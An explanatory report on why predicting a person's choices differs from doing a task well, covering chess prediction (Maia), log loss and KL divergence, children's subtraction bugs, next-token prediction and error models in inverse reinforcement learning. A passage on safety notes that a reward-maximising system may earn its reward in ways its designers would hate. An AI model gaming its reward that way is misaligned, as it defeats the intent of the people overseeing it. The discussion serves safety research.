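# When predicting a person's choices is harder than doing the task well

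## Two questions about a decision: what is best, and what this person will do

Making a good decision and predicting a person's decision are different problems, and a computer program can be excellent at the first but mediocre at the second. Researchers have measured this difference most closely in chess. According to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* (2020), chess programs have consistently beaten the best human players since 2005. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a program that predicts human moves and is right 57.1 percent of the time. The difference matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because one proposal for a safe system is to have it do whatever a person would do in its place, and such a system depends on its predictions of people.

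*Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020), the announcement of Maia-3's earliest predecessor, includes a position from a real game that shows how the best move can differ from the one a person will play. White has a pawn on the square b5 with two natural moves. Pushing it to b6 is tempting because it attacks Black's queen, but the queen then captures on c5 and most of White's large advantage disappears. Capturing on a6 instead (bxa6 in chess notation) forces open that side of the board, which is decisive.

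So bxa6 is the best move. In the game, White played b6.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, distinguish "What move should be played?" from "What move will a human play?". The answer to the second question depends on the player. In this position, the versions of Maia for players rated 1100 to 1400 predicted b6, and the versions for 1500 to 1900 predicted bxa6. These Elo ratings estimate playing strength from a player's results against other rated players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91 points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

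This report uses four terms to separate the two questions. The *human policy* gives the probability of each action a person might take in each situation. It can describe one person or a group, such as everyone with a rating near 1200. The *optimal policy* is the rule that does best at the task, whoever is acting. A *predictor* only assigns probabilities to what a person will do next. An *imitator* does what it predicts the person would do. Every imitator therefore contains a predictor, and when that predictor is wrong, the imitator does something the person would not have done.

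### Scoring a move and scoring a guess

For the first question, the score is task performance, measured by games won or the quality of each move. Chess allows an unusually strict definition of quality. From any position, best play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, which game theorists call the position's minimax value. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define a blunder as a move that worsens this value for the player who makes it. They could apply the definition exactly to positions with six or fewer pieces, because programmers have solved all of them by working backwards from final positions and storing the results in a table.

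With more pieces on the board, the minimax value usually can't be computed, so researchers use a strong chess program's evaluation instead. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) uses centipawn loss, which measures how much worse a move is than the program's top-rated move, in hundredths of a pawn.

Even the strict definition treats two moves as equal if both lead to a draw with perfect play, though one may give the opponent a much harder problem. Anderson and colleagues mention this and set it aside, which is reasonable for their purposes. But when a player wants to beat a particular person, predicting what that person will do can help in deciding which move is best.

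Predictions need their own scores. The most common one in chess is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the predictor's top guess is the move the human played. It is easy to understand, but it discards much of the information in the predicted probabilities. A predictor that gave the played move 49 percent and another move 51 percent is counted as wrong, just like one that gave the played move zero. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the move actually played, so the penalty is close to zero when the predictor was confident in that move and large when it was confident in a different one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

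### Three moves, worked through

Suppose 1,000 players of similar strength reach a position like the one above. (The numbers from here on are invented.) Half of them play b6, 30 percent play bxa6 and 20 percent play a quiet third move. Suppose a predictor has these frequencies exactly right but has no other information about the players.

Its top guess is b6 every time, and it is right 50 percent of the time. No other guess would do better. Its log loss is 0.69 nats when a player chooses b6 (minus the logarithm of 0.5), 1.20 when a player chooses bxa6 and 1.61 for the third move. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

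0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03 nats

Some papers, including *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), report perplexity, which is log loss on another scale. An average log loss of 1.03 nats is a perplexity of 2.8, about the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.8 moves.

So a perfect predictor misses half the time. It misses because the players vary, which creates *irreducible uncertainty*, the part of a choice that no predictor could foresee from the information it has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a coin toss, where even the best model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. They contrast this with someone who has no idea whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may feel just as unsure, but could resolve the uncertainty with a dictionary.

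How much of the uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information the predictor has. Suppose half of the 1,000 players are nearly out of time, and that these hurried players choose the three moves with frequencies of 80, 10 and 10 percent, while the others choose them with frequencies of 20, 50 and 30 percent. The average is still 50, 30 and 20. But a predictor that is given the clock times will predict b6 for the hurried players and bxa6 for the rest. It is right 65 percent of the time, and its average log loss falls to 0.83 nats. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a feature to the description of each case can resolve uncertainty that more examples without that feature would not.

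This is why low accuracy alone does not prove that a model is poor. Monroe and colleagues suspect a similar ceiling in real chess, with accuracy on weaker players levelling off at around 50 percent. This is hard to check. The example stipulates its frequencies, but most positions in real games occur only once, so nobody can count what 1,000 similar players would do. And as Maia Chess points out, the same person might choose differently if the position came up again. If a model scores 57 percent, we can't tell from the score how much of the remaining 43 percent a better model could predict.

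An imitator could use the predictions in this example in two ways. It could always play the most likely move, b6, which no group of players does. Or it could draw its moves at random with the predicted probabilities, which would reproduce the human policy exactly, including its mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu describe the aim of human-like play in this second way. The second imitator would agree with any particular player only 38 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), compared with 50 percent for the first. Two players from the group would also agree with each other 38 percent of the time.

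### How far apart two policies are

A second predictor assigns 80 percent to b6 and 10 percent to each of the others. Its top guess is also b6, so its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as the perfect predictor's. But its average log loss is 1.26 nats, because its loss is 2.30 nats whenever a player chooses anything other than b6.

The excess over the perfect predictor, 0.23 nats, is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the human policy from the forecast. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The direct calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each move and weights it by how often people play that move:

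0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.23 nats

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that average log loss always equals its minimum, the entropy of the true distribution (1.03 nats here), plus the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected log loss therefore does best by reporting honest probabilities. Accuracy gives no such incentive, because any forecast that ranks b6 first scores the same 50 percent.

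| Forecast for b6 / bxa6 / third move | Accuracy | Average log loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (perfect) | 50% | 1.03 | 0 |
| 80 / 10 / 10 (overconfident) | 50% | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (no information) | 33% | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 (the best move, always) | 30% | infinite | infinite |

The third row may be surprising because a forecast that treats all three moves as equally likely beats the overconfident one on log loss, although it is worse at naming the move. Waghmare and Ziegel note that scoring rules that reward honesty, of which log loss is one, can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The last row uses the optimal policy as a predictor. It is right 30 percent of the time, and its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to moves that people play.

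KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Weighting by the overconfident forecast's probabilities instead of the players' changes it only slightly, from 0.23 nats to 0.20. In other cases the order matters much more. Suppose people take some action once in a million times, and a system takes it one time in ten but otherwise behaves exactly as they do. The divergence is about 0.11 nats when weighted by what people do, because they almost never take that action, and about 1.06 nats when weighted by what the system does.

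### How a system comes to answer one question or the other

*Imitation learning* means training a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In chess, the program receives a position from a human game and assigns a probability to each legal move. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the move the person played slightly more probable, and repeats this over a great many positions. The procedure aims to minimize average log loss, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning already worked this way without being called imitation, since translation systems copy human translators and object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures.

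In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more of it. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, but defining the reward can be difficult. Christiano thought it was already challenging outside very simple and well-defined domains. Chess is an easy case because the result of the game can serve as the reward.

*Self-play* trains a game program only on games it plays against itself. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, starts with a neural network that moves more or less at random. Before each move, the program looks ahead through possible continuations, so it chooses better moves than the network would pick without looking ahead. The network then learns to predict those better moves and who won the game. The improved network makes the next round of looking ahead stronger, and the cycle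 repeats.

Self-play also involves a predictor, but it predicts the program's own search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used this to build Maia. They kept the general design of AlphaZero's network, replaced the self-play games with human ones and left out the look-ahead search. Much the same network can find the best move or predict a person's move, depending on whose moves it learns from.

Developers also combine the methods. When they improve a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly use a KL divergence to penalise it for straying from a more familiar "base policy". *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) favours weighting the divergence by how often the new system takes each action. As the one-in-a-million case shows, the penalty is then large if the new system often does what the base policy almost never does.

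### Why the gap matters for safe AI

Imitation has attracted people who worry about advanced AI because it promises to limit a system's behaviour without anyone having to spell out the limit. A system that maximises a reward may find ways of earning it that its designers never considered and would hate, whereas an imitator aims only at what a person would do. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls the simplest version a copycat and says its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but he argues that the idea is seriously flawed. Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more favourable in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they reply to six arguments that an advanced system trained this way would threaten human extinction.

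The appeal of imitating people rests entirely on the second question, what this person will do, while much of AI's usefulness comes from the first, what is best. Suppose that bxa6 wins 80 percent of the time in the invented position, b6 wins 55 percent and the third move 50. The optimal policy wins 80 percent of its games but is little help in predicting what people do. A perfect imitator wins 61.5 percent, the same as the players, because it makes their mistakes equally often. An imperfect imitator departs from the human policy in places that nobody chose, and there the promise that it will never do what a person wouldn't do no longer holds. If predicting people is the harder problem, such departures could persist in systems that already do the task better than any person. Anyone who wants the 80 percent win rate has to depart from the human policy on purpose, and needs some other reason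 to trust the system where it does.

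## What "harder" means, and whether predicting people always is

One problem can be harder than another because it needs more data, more computation or a longer description. Data is the number of examples a system has to see before it does well enough, computation is the number of steps it takes to produce an answer, and description length is the size of the shortest program that does well enough, however slowly it runs. All three depend on where we set "well enough". For example, guessing a chess player's move correctly half the time is easier than guessing it correctly 57 percent of the time.

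Predicting a chess player's moves takes more data and a longer description than playing perfectly, but far less computation, so which is harder depends on the measure. A program of a few pages could play perfect chess by trying every legal continuation to the end of the game. It needs no examples, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Maia predicts a human player's move without looking ahead, so each prediction takes little computation. But nobody could have written Maia from the rules of chess. It had to learn from a great many human games, and the only description anyone has of what it learned is a very long list of numbers.

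Irreducible uncertainty is separate from all of these. The best possible predictor of a coin toss is trivial, because it gives each side a 50 percent chance. More examples, more computing time or a larger model can help with a hard problem, but they can't improve on that prediction.

### A child's subtraction

A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column answers 45 to 52 − 17 and 325 to 403 − 128, when the correct answers are 35 and 275. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) called this kind of error a bug, meaning a small, precise fault in a procedure that the child otherwise follows faithfully. They thought arithmetic was a compelling example of how much harder it is to find out what is wrong with a student's method than to do the sum.

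The correct procedure is the same for everyone, but the faulty ones are not. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, printed a catalogue of the subtraction bugs their group had observed. Here is what five of them do to the same two problems:

| Procedure | 52 − 17 | 403 − 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 275 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 45 | 325 |
| Borrows ten but never reduces the next column | 45 | 385 |
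| Borrows ten but takes nothing from the left if the next digit is 0 | 35 | 285 |
| Turns the 0 into 9 when borrowing, and stops there | 35 | 375 |
| Skips the 0 and borrows twice from the digit beyond it | 35 | 185 |

A teacher who has seen only the answer 45 can't tell whether to expect 325 or 385 on the next problem, and one who has seen only 35 can't even tell that anything is wrong. The six procedures all give different answers to the second problem, so a teacher can learn more from one well-chosen question than from a page of similar ones. Harder problems allow more kinds of mistakes. Brown and colleagues list more than twenty answers that bugs can produce for 15,300 − 9,522.

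Somebody who knows that a child has the smaller-from-larger bug can predict every answer with less work than it takes to get the answers right. The buggy procedure is, if anything, simpler than the correct one because it has no borrowing. Computation was hardly a constraint even in 1977, when Brown and colleagues' program could run through all the single and combined bugs in about two seconds of computer time.

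The predictor needs the catalogue and some evidence about this child. *Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987) reports that the catalogue came from 1,325 students who took a 15-question test, and that it contained 110 single bugs and 20 compound ones. Finding those 130 entries took data from more than a thousand children, but picking out one of them takes only about seven yes-or-no answers if they are all equally common.

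People can also go wrong when gathering evidence. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers question a simulated student with a hidden bug. One team learned that the student answered 13 to 17 + 5, then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that whenever a column came to more than 9, the student added the two digits of that total and wrote down the result. This rule fits all three problems, but it predicts 51 for 21 + 39, and the student answered 15. Adding up every digit in the problem, regardless of column, gives the same first three answers and 15 for the fourth.

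The same work describes a real boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. The researchers thought so too at first. But whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carried digit and forgot the units. Asked to add 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191. The uncertainty about his answers had looked irreducible only because nobody had thought of the rule.

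This success had limits. For Brown and VanLehn, saying that a child has a bug means predicting the actual digits of the wrong answers. They accept that children also make slips, unintended errors that follow no rule. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that some bugs give way to others within a short time. Orey and Burton (1992) write in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that such programs failed to diagnose about half of the children. Slips, changing methods and bugs missing from the catalogue probably all contributed to these failures, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Some failures may also have come from looking only at final answers. Orey mentions two other researchers who found it crucial to see the children's worksheets, with their crossings-out and borrowed digits.

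### Playing safe and playing to win

A subtraction problem has one right answer no matter who solves it, but the difficulty of rock-paper-scissors depends on what the player is trying to achieve.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, without needing a model of that opponent. The best predictor of her moves is as simple as her strategy, but it is right only a third of the time on average.

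But she also breaks even against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If she always played paper against him, she would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. To discover this, she has to predict him, which takes data. Over 36 rounds, chance typically shifts the observed share of rocks by about 8 percentage points, half the gap between his 50 percent and a random player's 33 percent. She therefore needs a few dozen rounds before she can be fairly sure of his habit. Always playing paper also gives up her safety, because if he notices, he can play scissors and win every round.

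She doesn't need a very accurate model, though. The average gain from paper is the probability of rock minus the probability of scissors. Her choice is the same whether he plays rock 50 or 60 percent of the time. So even when winning requires some prediction, it may require much less than a full model of how the person plays.

### Does predicting human text stop at human ability?

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict text, most of which people wrote. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It's tempting to conclude that a system trained this way can't become more capable than the people who wrote the text. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued that this is a mistake. His argument goes roughly like this:

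1. The training score depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. How clever the writer was doesn't enter into it.
2. Some text is much easier to produce than to predict.
3. So predicting text as well as possible can take abilities that the writer didn't have.
4. Training therefore continues to favour better predictors even after a model has reached human ability.

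The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one line reads 8,633, 89, 97. The person who wrote that line picked two primes and multiplied them. A predictor that has read only as far as 8,633 has to find the factors, which takes up to 24 divisions if it tests primes one after another. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a laptop can still multiply them in an instant, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time on any existing computer.

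Factoring is an extreme case, but text often gives a result before the details that led to it, or reports facts that the writer looked up. A news story records what happened that day, and the results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found. The writer only had to observe these things. Writers also spend hours polishing passages that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token. A good predictor must also anticipate a person's mistakes, which the person can make without knowing they are coming.

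Yudkowsky's example of invented words is less convincing. He imagines a mind that hears someone making up nonsense, has perhaps read everything that person ever posted online, and gives the right next word a 20 percent chance. A commenter replied that this would take so much data and such abundant computation that the mind belongs in philosophical thought experiments, and that a more realistic system would probably put little effort into modelling random strings. Factoring 8,633 is difficult only because of the computation, since the factors follow from the number itself, but we don't know how much of a made-up word follows from anything the predictor could observe. No amount of intelligence will help predict the part that doesn't.

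Still, the factoring example alone is enough to support the claim that the task can require more than human ability. Yudkowsky went further and wrote that the task is "harder than being an actual human". The same commenter objected that being a human has no fixed difficulty. Brains also constantly predict what the senses will report, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as perfect text prediction. To compare the two tasks, we need to set a level of performance for each. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could predict text at GPT-4's level but couldn't do everything people do. People couldn't predict text that well but could do the rest, which doesn't put either one above the other.

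Christiano similarly thought that getting a perfect score on GPT-4's training task would be far harder than being a human, but that getting GPT-4's score was probably much easier than doing what humans do at a human level. Someone in the discussion gave the example of rock-paper-scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of their opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games is unimpressive, because random moves would achieve that on average.

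Yudkowsky then restated his claim more narrowly, and the narrower version is correct. He had been answering people who thought that training on human text could never produce abilities beyond the writers' own, and he agreed that the task isn't harder in principle than everything humans evolved to do.

It concerns what training favours, though, and a particular model may learn much less. Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. The training score doesn't show which. Suppose we ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. Christiano expected models near the limit of perfect prediction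 to have no real use for those steps. Well before that limit, he thought only experiments could settle the question.

### People and machines guess the next word

People can write coherent English, but they are worse than language models at predicting the next token of it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read web text one token at a time and guessed what came next. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56 percent of the time, and a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

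Some of the gap came from the way models split text into odd fragments. It narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words.

Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to measure people's perplexity, which is harder because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, they asked 54 people to judge how likely the true next token was compared with an alternative. A token's probability can be calculated from these ratios. If a person thinks one alternative is half as likely as the true word and another is a quarter as likely, and there are no others, the true word has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 percent. The researchers sampled the alternatives from a language model, GPT-2 small, and corrected for how often it proposed each one. People did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is less reliable than the first, because people who are bad at stating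 probabilities get worse scores, and some players found the scoring confusing.

One reason competent writers predict so poorly, according to Shlegeris and colleagues, is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have predicted better than people partly because they store more general knowledge.

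Researchers have more recently asked whether models that predict text well also predict what readers expect. Here guessing the next word is the task, and readers' expectations are the human behaviour to model. People read expected words faster, so reading times give some evidence of what they expected. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that models better at predicting the next word also used to explain reading times better, but that in studies from about 2022 onwards, the better predictors explained them worse.

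Oh and Linzen blame the models' memory, which is better than readers'. A model easily completes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", a fact many readers never learned or have forgotten. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers train some models on as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep earlier parts of a text available in a way that readers can't. Oh and Linzen cite studies in which models fitted reading times better when they were trained on less text or had less access to earlier words. They describe the evidence on long-term memory as preliminary and correlational.

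The result depends on which behaviour one predicts. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used the words people typed when asked to continue 3,085 unfinished sentences, with at least 100 responses to each. Across models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), larger ones matched people's guesses better, but even the best gave a probability of only about 25 percent to words that three quarters of people chose. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found a strong overall correlation, with the worst agreement on less likely words, though sparse human responses may explain part of that. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) suggests that typing a guess and reading a sentence may involve different mental processes.

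None of this proves that readers are intrinsically harder to predict than text. These models learned from text, not from readers' guesses, so their errors mainly show that skill at a task is a poor substitute for data about people. But such data can be very expensive. Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably measuring the difference between two unlikely words would take responses from many millions of participants.

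### When prediction is the easier problem

Anyone can predict that a person with pencil and paper will fail to factor a 600-digit product of two large primes, even though factoring it is infeasible. They can also use two Elo ratings and a short formula to predict that a grandmaster will almost certainly beat a beginner, without having to find a good move.

These predictions are easy partly because they are coarse. Predicting which wrong factors the person will write down before giving up is harder, and much of that uncertainty may be irreducible. But even detailed predictions can be easy once the teacher knows the cause of an error, as with the child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

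Predicting people tends to be harder when the rules or the goal fix the right answer but people depart from it in many different ways, and when the prediction has to be detailed. The predictor then needs data about people and a description of their habits, and being good at the task provides neither. Prediction can also take more computation than the person used, as when the person multiplied two primes and the predictor has to recover them from the product. Doing the task well is harder when people fail at it in the same simple way, when a rough forecast is enough, or when a person's method is simpler than the correct one and the predictor already knows it. When people reliably reach the only right answer, as most adults do with 52 − 17, predicting the answer and working it out are the same problem.

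## Models of human error, and why they do not reveal what a person wants

A woman misses her train. She could have made a *random slip*, such as tapping seven instead of six when she set her alarm. She could have a *systematic bias*, such as always underestimating how long she takes to pack. She could have had a *false belief*, such as thinking the train left at 9:15 when it left at 9:05. The cause could also be *limited planning*, if she worked out how to get to the station but didn't think far enough ahead to bring her ticket. Or it could be an *idiosyncrasy*, a regularity in one person's choices that otherwise similar people don't share, such as always going back once to check the stove.

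Anyone who wants to predict her next trip or help her needs to know which of these happened. A slip gives little information about the next trip and adds to the irreducible uncertainty, while the other causes are regular enough for a predictor to learn. Telling her the correct departure time corrects a false belief, but it won't help if she packs too slowly.

The categories overlap. *More Than Irrational* (2025) belongs to a line of research that treats irrational behaviour as the result of using sensible methods with limited resources, here limited memory. This is a form of *bounded rationality*, which means choosing sensibly under limits of time, memory, knowledge and computation. If imagining every step of a trip were more trouble than occasionally missing a train, forgetting the ticket now and then could even be part of a good policy.

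An *error model* describes how a person's choices depart from what would best serve their goals. Researchers need one for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and look for rewards that would have led the person to act as they did, given how that person tends to go wrong. If the error model is wrong, researchers can take a person's mistakes as evidence of what that person wants.

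### The noisy-choice model

In the most popular model of human error, called the Boltzmann model or noisy rationality, a person is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

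Suppose one option is worth 1 to a person, the other is worth 0, and β is 2. The better option gets a weight of e², or 7.39, and the worse one gets e⁰, or 1. The person therefore picks the better option with probability 7.39/8.39, which is 88 percent.

Now suppose a second person values the options at 2 and 0 and has a β of 1. The weights are again e² and 1, so the probability is again 88 percent. This person cares twice as much about the choice as the first and is half as reliable, but nobody could tell the two apart by watching them choose. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that changing a person's β has exactly the same effect on their behavior as multiplying all their rewards by the same factor.

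Choices alone can't separate β, which measures how reliably a person picks the option he values more, from the scale of his rewards. This does no harm if β is the same in everything he does, because multiplying all the rewards by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But suppose a man picks the better of two breakfasts 88 percent of the time and the better of two pensions only 60 percent of the time. The product of β and the difference in value is then 2 for breakfasts and about 0.4 for pensions. A financial adviser would want to know whether he cares less about his pension than about his breakfast or is worse at judging pensions, but these choices fit either explanation.

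Researchers can let β vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses separate rationality settings for a person's initial demonstrations and for later ones targeted at particular features of the task, while assuming that the goal stays the same. But these settings have to be chosen, and the paper based its choice on tests with simulated human feedback.

Economists use the same formula but explain the noise differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models in which people always choose what is best for them, but the observer sees only some of the information they act on. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 88 percent of mornings and walks on the rest. She may be choosing carelessly, or she may walk when it's sunny. A predictor without weather data would make the same forecast in both cases. But a system meant to improve on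 her choices would put her on the bus every day if it treated walking as a mistake, and that would make her life worse if she had good reason to walk.

### A mistake that looks like a wish

The Boltzmann model works badly when a person keeps making the same mistake. One example is the child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, working through ten problems like 52 − 17. For simplicity, we assume that he can write only the right answer or the one his faulty method produces, that the answer he wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and that β is 2.

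The model gives ten wrong answers in a row a probability of 0.12¹⁰, about 6 in 10 billion, if the child wants right answers, and 0.88¹⁰, or 28 percent, if he wants wrong ones. Under the model, his answers therefore favour the conclusion that he wants to be wrong by a factor of about 450 million. Changing β doesn't fix this. If he wants right answers, the ten wrong ones are most probable when β is 0 and he writes each answer at random, and even then their probability is only 1 in 1,024. If he wants wrong answers, a large β makes them almost certain.

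In an interview with Filan, Rohin Shah said that the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random. If someone wants to do well but makes the same mistake every time, the model treats this like a coin that keeps coming up tails. The assumption that they wanted the bad result therefore fits their behavior better. Shah still thought the model was a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and ranks better actions higher.

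Anyone designing a tutoring program would assume from the start that children don't want wrong answers. They would be relying on what they already believed about children, not on anything they learned from this child's answers.

In less familiar cases the misreading is harder to spot. *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After observing six days of delay, a system that uses the Boltzmann model infers with high confidence that the task matters less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does it, the system attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate.

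Steinhardt and Evans also tried a system that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias in which people give far too much weight to the immediate future. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate it with money. Most people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, some of them take the $100. With this bias included, the system never became confident that Alice didn't care.

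### Models with beliefs and partial plans

A man who walks to a closed cafe probably didn't know it was closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a system that assumes he knew would infer that he wanted a walk. Similarly, it might infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. To avoid these mistakes, an error model has to include what people believe and how far ahead they think.

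Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a model of this kind in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. The simulated person looks ahead by a limited and partly random amount, acts on that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out. The person may also carry out an action by accident, or briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear" with lettered blocks.

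They tested it with a maze where a character tries to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one sequence, the character uses a key on the first door on the way to the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, people watching realised that the character wanted the red gem. With the Boltzmann model, the probability of the red gem fell at that moment and the probability of the yellow gem rose, because the yellow gem was the only one still within reach. Over 16 sequences, the richer model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average judgment of 18 people. It did slightly worse than simpler models on sequences where the character only took a few stray steps.

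These results are about how people interpret mistakes. The researchers designed the mistakes themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real people go wrong in these ways.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. They assumed that players act nearly optimally given mistaken beliefs about the game's physics. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example. From tasks with known goals, they estimated what players thought the controls did. Their program could then infer where a player was trying to go and take the action that would get there. In a study with 12 people, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the true physics did.

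Reddy and colleagues needed several tasks with known goals to narrow down a player's beliefs, because with only one task, every action fits the belief that it leads straight to the target. Their method could in principle estimate beliefs without known goals, but they found that this was usually too difficult.

All these models assume that the way a person chooses stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption, because when people are still learning a task, their mistakes change as they learn.

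A richer model usually predicts better, but better prediction doesn't guarantee a better account of what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the plan could get all 100 right, but a small error in the plan's details might make two of its predictions wrong, and it would then score worse than the model with the completely wrong goal. Real behaviour has more detail, which can reveal the goal. For example, the way someone studies may show that they are preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but note that simple models that ignored the underlying mechanism have beaten more faithful ones, as when language models that ignored grammar predicted text better than ones built on it.

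### Knowing everything a person would do

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Christiano imagines that prediction is completely solved. We have a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

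The table isn't enough to show what a person wants. Suppose a father playing chess with his young daughter reaches the position with the pawn on b5 and pushes it to b6, which loses most of his advantage. The table contains the same move whether he overlooked her queen's reply or wanted to give her a chance. Other entries help, such as what he plays against his colleagues or what he would answer if we asked him, but those are behaviour too, and someone has to interpret them. He might play worse against colleagues because they make him nervous, and he might deny letting his daughter win because she is in the room.

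A system that copies the table exactly wins no more often than the people it copies. To win more, it has to play bxa6 where people play b6, so its designers must first decide that b6 is a mistake. The rules of chess make that decision easy, provided the player wants to win, but few other activities have rules that define success.

This is why Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". It determines which parts of a person's behaviour a system should keep. He didn't expect it to be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Developers also can't train it in the usual way, because training rewards accuracy, and an accurate model reproduces the mistakes too.

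Christiano thought inverse reinforcement learning could work in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. His example, driving from one place to another, was a good one. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But Christiano doubted the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought progress in cognitive science would more likely show that the question was badly defined than answer it.

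### Rival goals that fit the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which takes a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward fit the person if together they produce the policy the person actually follows.

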